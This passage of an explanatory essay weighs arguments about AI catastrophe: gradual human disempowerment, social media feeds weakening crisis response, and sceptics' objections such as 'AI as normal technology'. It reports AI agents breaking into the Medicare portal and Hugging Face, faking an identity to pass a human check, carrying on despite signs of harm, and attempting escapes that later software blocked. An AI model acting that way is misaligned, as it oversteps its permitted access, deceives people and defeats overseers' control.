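People could also vote to keep control. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Norway is a counterexample to their comparison with oil states. It earns a great deal from oil but remains one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because its democracy was well established before it found any. Strong institutions can evidently survive a change in where a state's money comes from. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, so its example doesn't show whether democracy would survive in the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues, where the state no longer needs its citizens' work.

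Laws could reserve certain jobs for people, such as those of judges and army officers. This response is more promising because it would deliberately keep the state dependent on people. But it would make government slower and more expensive, and a state that feared a fully automated rival might decide it could not accept those drawbacks. Kulveit and his co-authors concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

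Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group too fatalistic. Their scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that corrects them, and people put up little resistance to their own decline. Workers have resisted new technology before: English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ.

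These examples suggest that people are unlikely to surrender control quietly, but the machine-breakers lost, and mechanisation continued. Those workers could threaten their employers because the employers still needed labour. AI might take that power away, so resistance would be most effective early.

People can check the theory as events unfold. The proposed measures are AI's share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the amount of popular culture it produces. If labour's share of income stays near 60 per cent while AI improves greatly, the economic part of the argument will be much weaker.

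### Feeds as amplifiers

If social media feeds fit any route to catastrophe, it is the accumulative one. Kulveit and his co-authors treat them as an early case of machines influencing culture, since people already write to suit recommender systems. Researchers have linked social media to serious harms, including violence, but none is catastrophic in the sense used here.

Social media feeds could most plausibly contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, by weakening a society's response to a crisis such as a pandemic or a power grid failure. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash and people riot. Years of deepfakes and targeted disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, so efforts to restore order fail and regional conflicts grow into wars. Kamyshev (2022), in *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6*, blames social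 media for a loss of social cohesion and argues that a divided society struggles even to discuss its largest dangers, but he offers no measurements.

Even a small effect of social media feeds on crisis response could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe crisis has a 20 per cent chance of occurring over some period, and that the response to it fails 10 per cent of the time. The risk of a crisis with a failed response is then 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 per cent. If feeds worsen public information and this raises the failure rate to 15 per cent, the risk rises to 3 per cent, a 50 per cent increase, even though a crisis is no more likely to occur.

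Nobody has measured that failure rate or how much feeds change it. If feeds raised it from 10 to 10.5 per cent, the risk would be 2.1 per cent. They might also lower it, because they help people to spread warnings and organise. A failure rate of 8 per cent would reduce the risk to 1.6 per cent. A failed response would not usually be existential. If one failure in ten led to a collapse without recovery, the original example would add 0.1 percentage points to existential risk.

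The feed experiments did not test how well whole societies cope with emergencies, so they do not supply the missing number. After more than a decade of engagement ranking, supporters of both American parties still want AI kept under human control, which is slightly reassuring.

### Whether the damage could be permanent

Societies have recovered from propaganda and civil war. Germans lived under Nazi propaganda for 12 years, and some kept its prejudices for decades, but West Germany held free elections four years after the war. Spain's civil war ended in 1939 with a dictatorship that lasted until 1975, and Spaniards voted freely again in 1977. Rwanda's recovery from the 1994 genocide has been partial. It rebuilt its economy and public order, but its government tolerates little opposition.

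New media have caused long upheavals too. Printing spread across Europe from the 1450s and carried the ideas of the Reformation. Jedlička considers printing a plausible contributor to the religious conflicts that followed, including the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, which killed millions. Europeans took most of two centuries to adapt to print.

This record gives good reason to think that people could recover from the damage done by social media feeds. Companies can change a ranking formula in an afternoon, although trust and political habits would take much longer to repair. The record is less useful for judging catastrophic harm, because each of these disasters left large parts of the world intact. West Germany, for instance, rebuilt with American help, but a worldwide collapse would leave nobody to provide such help.

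Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points out how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would last. The same connections helped scientists share the virus's genetic sequence and develop vaccines within a year.

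Kulveit and his co-authors have a better reason to doubt that the historical record is a reliable guide. Every abusive government so far has needed people to work, fight and obey, so it had to meet some of their needs or eventually fall. A government that ran on AI could stay in power after losing its people's consent, and no past recovery tests that possibility.

To be permanent, the loss of influence would also have to be worldwide. If Jedlička is right that countries will adopt AI in different ways, some will probably keep people in charge for longer, and their citizens could help others to recover, as outsiders have before. Kulveit's group expects competition to eliminate such countries, because automated rivals would be richer and better armed. Whether gradual disempowerment would be existential or only a long and serious setback therefore depends largely on how much wealth and military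 strength a country would lose by continuing to rely on its own people.

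## Objections that the whole concern is overstated

A person can accept the warnings about social media feeds without accepting those about advanced AI, and vice versa. Russell, Harari and Harris accept both. In 2021 the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin accepted only the warnings about social media. Writing in the Guardian about Russell's Reith Lectures, they wanted governments to rein in the large technology companies but treated superintelligence as a remote prospect. AI agents have improved so quickly since then that their view of the timing needs a fresh argument, though their case against the companies does not depend on when superintelligence arrives.

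The opposite view is that only advanced AI is dangerous, which Harris complained of hearing from effective altruists. The small effects found in the feed experiments give this view some support, although the experiments did not cover attacks on refugees or the violence in Myanmar.

The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) dismisses warnings about both social media and AI. It accuses Harris, Harari and others of moving on to AI when their alarm about social media began to seem quaint.

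### Earlier alarms about new media

Eighteenth-century critics feared that novels would corrupt the young. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. The psychologist Amy Orben opens *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with Preston's study. In Orben's account, a new technology worries parents, politicians ask scientists to investigate, and the scientists start again from almost nothing. Another technology arrives before they have an answer, and people worry about that instead. Her main complaint is that the science is too slow to guide policy, which does not imply that every worry was false.

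Harris is open to this kind of criticism because he said in the 2020 film *The Social Dilemma* that nobody had ever talked about the bicycle as people now talk about social media, when Victorian doctors had warned that cycling would leave women with a permanently strained "bicycle face". The Daily Beast also examines the survey of AI researchers cited in the 2023 "first contact" essay. The organisers contacted 4,271 people, but only about 150 answered the question about extinction, partly because only some participants were asked it. Even so, 150 answers are a thin basis for a claim about what AI researchers believe.

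A long run of false alarms is a good reason to ignore alarm as such, but not to think a technology safer because people are worried about it. Suppose that one new technology in 20 does grave harm, and that people raise the alarm about 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 80 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, they would warn about 47 or 48 of the 50 harmful ones and 760 of the 950 harmless ones. About 6 per cent of the technologies they warned about would be harmful, compared with 5 per cent of all technologies.

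The 5 per cent also depends on which technologies are counted. Warnings about novels and comic books look foolish now, but warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol were right. Even media have a mixed record, since radio, which worried Preston, later helped to spread genocide in Rwanda. An AI agent that can break into a database has at least as much in common with industrial hazards as with a novel. The historical record could not include a warning of human extinction that proved correct, because nobody would have been left to record it.

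False alarms do cause harm. The Daily Beast blames exaggerated fears for holding back nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and for encouraging China's one-child policy. The article presents these harms as confidently as Harris presents the ones he warns about, and the history of each is more complicated than it suggests. Still, anyone who proposes to delay a useful technology should consider the harm the delay would do.

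### AI as a normal technology

Another group of sceptics expects AI to change the world, but slowly enough for people to stay in charge. The best-known statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They offer the essay as a worldview, and its main premises are:

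- AI does good or harm when people put it to use, not when a laboratory invents it.
- Organisations adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes are costly, so the large economic effects will take decades.
- Power matters more than intelligence, and many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where a cleverer design cannot remove them.
- People can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals.

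To support the second premise, they reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that these are the most cautious users, and that the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy a tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The adopters who matter most in the group's scenario are AI laboratories, governments and armies, and the laboratories can use their own models without anyone's permission.

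The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted their view of the labour market in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. According to Narayanan, many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need programmers and release software only moderately faster.

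In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. The year's mathematical discoveries therefore do not test it. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which Quanta Magazine reported, is compatible with the thesis, but almost any laboratory result would be, which makes the thesis hard to refute.

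Narayanan and Kapoor did make one testable prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But the prediction has narrowly survived, because when the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals' lead had been 20 points in spring 2025, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bots should improve little beyond their current level.

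"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The large persuasion experiments measured changes of opinion, so they do not settle whether this prediction is correct.

The accidents of 2026 are a harder test of the first premise. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face during the company's own training and testing, when no hospital or bank had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting a model to the internet already counts as putting it to use. But in that case the developer alone decides when a model is put to use, so everyone else's caution offers no protection.

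The guide also says that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Some of the 2026 incidents went unnoticed for weeks, but Anthropic's later software for blocking escape attempts suggests that better control was available and that the companies had not made enough use of it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the engineering more than their confidence in institutions.

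Narayanan's position on AI that improves itself seems to have changed. In the guide, he and Kapoor said that people need not worry as much about the speed of development, even if AI began to improve its own design. A year later, commenting on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI was doing, Narayanan still expected people to remain a bottleneck, because some essential work is too vague to hand over as a task, but he added that this bottleneck is necessary for control. "Full" self-improvement, a closed loop with no people in it, is "where this balance of agency can break", and he considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He does not think that even this would necessarily produce superintelligence, but he now accepts that one way of developing AI could be dangerous in itself, before any outside organisation adopts the result.

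Slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals either, as Kapoor and Narayanan say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to Thompson, because criminals don't face the procurement processes that slow organisations down. They argue that society should become more resilient to attacks, wherever they come from. Hospitals and power grids could use AI to find their own weaknesses, for example, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. They prefer this to restricting powerful models, because openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions provide only a few months' delay, that time has to be used to prepare.

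Building resilience is sensible, and would make hospitals safer even if AI progress stopped. But as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, it needs a government able to pass laws, spend money and coordinate its agencies, and the American government is not good at this. Social media feeds are a normal technology, yet the European Union made its first finding against engagement-based recommendations only in 2026. Someone could therefore accept the whole normal-technology view and still expect AI to do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it.

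### Whether the industry invented the danger

In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Ball is dismayed that so few journalists asked where such claims come from. Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, which makes calling AI dangerous a way of boasting about it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, likewise describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

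AI companies do have a motive to exaggerate the danger. A company about to sell shares gains if investors believe its product could change everything, and a frightened government may write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

But a company's motive for repeating a claim does not show that the claim is false, and this one is older than the industry. Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man had an AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Russell and Bengio made their careers in universities. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world, so promoting that company is an unlikely motive. Some warnings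 are less independent than others. Elon Musk, for example, has backed the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Even so, marketing cannot explain all the warnings, because many come from people with nothing to sell.

Ball's argument about expertise is stronger. Someone working at Anthropic may learn how a model behaves in tests, but they learn little there about how governments or armies would respond to a crisis. Hubinger's 10 per cent is one informed person's opinion, and reporters should not treat it like an engineer's failure rate.

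Both sides also face suspicion about their motives. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. She may be right, but the reason for the essay's popularity is not evidence for or against its claims.

A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

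That is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about politics, because it is easier for a person to worry about a second risk than for a parliament to find time to debate it. The European Commission has so far kept issuing findings against Meta and TikTok while extinction was in the headlines, but it already had a law and a staff devoted to platforms. Distraction is more likely in the US Congress, which would first have to find time to write such a law.

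### What evidence an unprecedented event requires

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) makes the most systematic case that the fear of AI catastrophe is speculation. The researchers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg, searched two large databases of academic journals and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. At least two of the researchers read each paper.

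The reviewers found bold claims with little support. Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humanity, and a considerable proportion defined dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or similar qualities without showing how software could acquire them. Almost none discussed the chips, investment and politics on which AI depends. Numerical probabilities were common, but the estimates differed too much to justify the precision they implied. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while another suggested that language-based agents could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. The reviewers conclude that such scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

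This verdict is fair for many papers but less fair for the argument itself. The search took place in September 2024, four months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared and long before any agent had broken into a government website. Much work on AI safety also never reaches the journals these databases cover, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they missed some of the field's views. The main theoretical argument, Omohundro's, requires only a system that pursues a goal competently, not a conscious one. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, thinks people wrongly attribute human drives to machines, but accepts that a system competing for resources could develop a tendency to preserve itself, as living things did without wanting to.

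Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into questions to ask of any such forecast: does it rest on games and benchmarks, does it take account of economics and politics, and does its author gain from the attention? The first question reveals a weakness in the forecasts of superintelligence in 2027, which rely heavily on measured performance at well-defined tasks. That criticism doesn't apply to the Medicare intrusion, which happened to a real agency.

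It would be unreasonable to demand an example of the catastrophe itself. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, opens with a risk that people assessed without one. Before the first atomic test in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei and set the whole atmosphere on fire. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood.

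A sceptic can fairly say that nobody has derived an AI catastrophe from known laws. However, AI also has no derived margin of safety like the one for the first nuclear test in 1945, when the people who wanted to run the test had to find that margin.

It is more realistic to ask for evidence about each step that a catastrophe would require. Agents do break rules to finish tasks. AI is probably speeding up AI research, although estimates of how much vary widely. Researchers have hardly tested whether agents doing ordinary work would resist an unmistakable order to stop, and there is no evidence that any system could defeat humanity. History offers evidence about some of the steps. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, matches fears about superintelligence with past cases in which a similar pattern did serious harm. But its author chose cases because they had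 ended badly, so they show that such patterns can do serious harm, but not how often they do.

Many sceptics start from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Williams accepts the principle but gives an example of how it can mislead. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This counts against confident scepticism about what AI will be able to do, though an AI that can do olympiad mathematics is not necessarily harder to control.

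The amount of evidence needed also depends on the precaution proposed. If a precaution would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 100 times as much as the precaution, it is worth taking when that chance is above 2 per cent. At 2 per cent, the expected loss it prevents equals its cost. Someone who puts the risk at 3 per cent should therefore make the same choice as Hubinger, who puts it above 10 per cent. An equally effective precaution at a tenth of the cost would be worth taking above 0.2 per cent. Testing models before release may therefore require much weaker evidence than halting all research.

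This reasoning can be abused. Some philosophers count everyone who might ever live among the losses, which makes the catastrophe so bad that almost any probability of it would justify almost any precaution. Bareis and colleagues are right to distrust that step, but the argument doesn't depend on counting future people, because the lives of eight billion people are already at stake.

### Whether feeds and agents are too different to compare

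A critic could grant everything bad that anyone has said about feeds and still deny that it has any bearing on advanced AI. Developers train both kinds of system on a proxy, but the systems differ in most of the ways that matter for control:

| | Social media feed | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Choose and order posts | Anything its tools allow |
| Planning | Usually one post at a time | Over hundreds of steps |
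| What it has learned about its developers | Nothing | A great deal, from text |
| Grasp of what users mean | None beyond patterns in their behaviour | Usually good |
| Repairing a mistake | Change the formula before the next refresh | Sometimes impossible |

Some of these differences make agents safer. In one thought experiment, a machine told to make a million paper clips does so, but because it can never be quite certain of its count, it converts the solar system into equipment for counting them again. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that today's most advanced systems seem much more human than Russell, Bostrom or Yudkowsky could have anticipated. A language model can recognise that nobody wants this outcome, whereas a social media feed has never been able to understand what its users want. It is doubtful that any feed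 has even learned to change its users.

Other differences make agents more dangerous than feeds. An agent can break into a server or invent an identity to get past a human check, which a feed cannot do. An agent that can work out what people want may still not do it. Mythos 5, for example, carried on despite signs of real harm.

The critic is therefore largely right about the machines. The case for worrying about agents rests on Omohundro's argument and on what agents have done, so if Russell and Harris dropped the comparison, they would lose a vivid illustration but little evidence.

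The comparison between social media algorithms and AI agents holds up better when applied to the people in charge, since Facebook's managers could have switched off engagement ranking and did not. Switching off an agent is easy at present, partly because few businesses need one to operate. A company that relies on agents for payroll and customer service may find them as hard to give up as Facebook found its ranking formula, even if the agents obey every order to stop.
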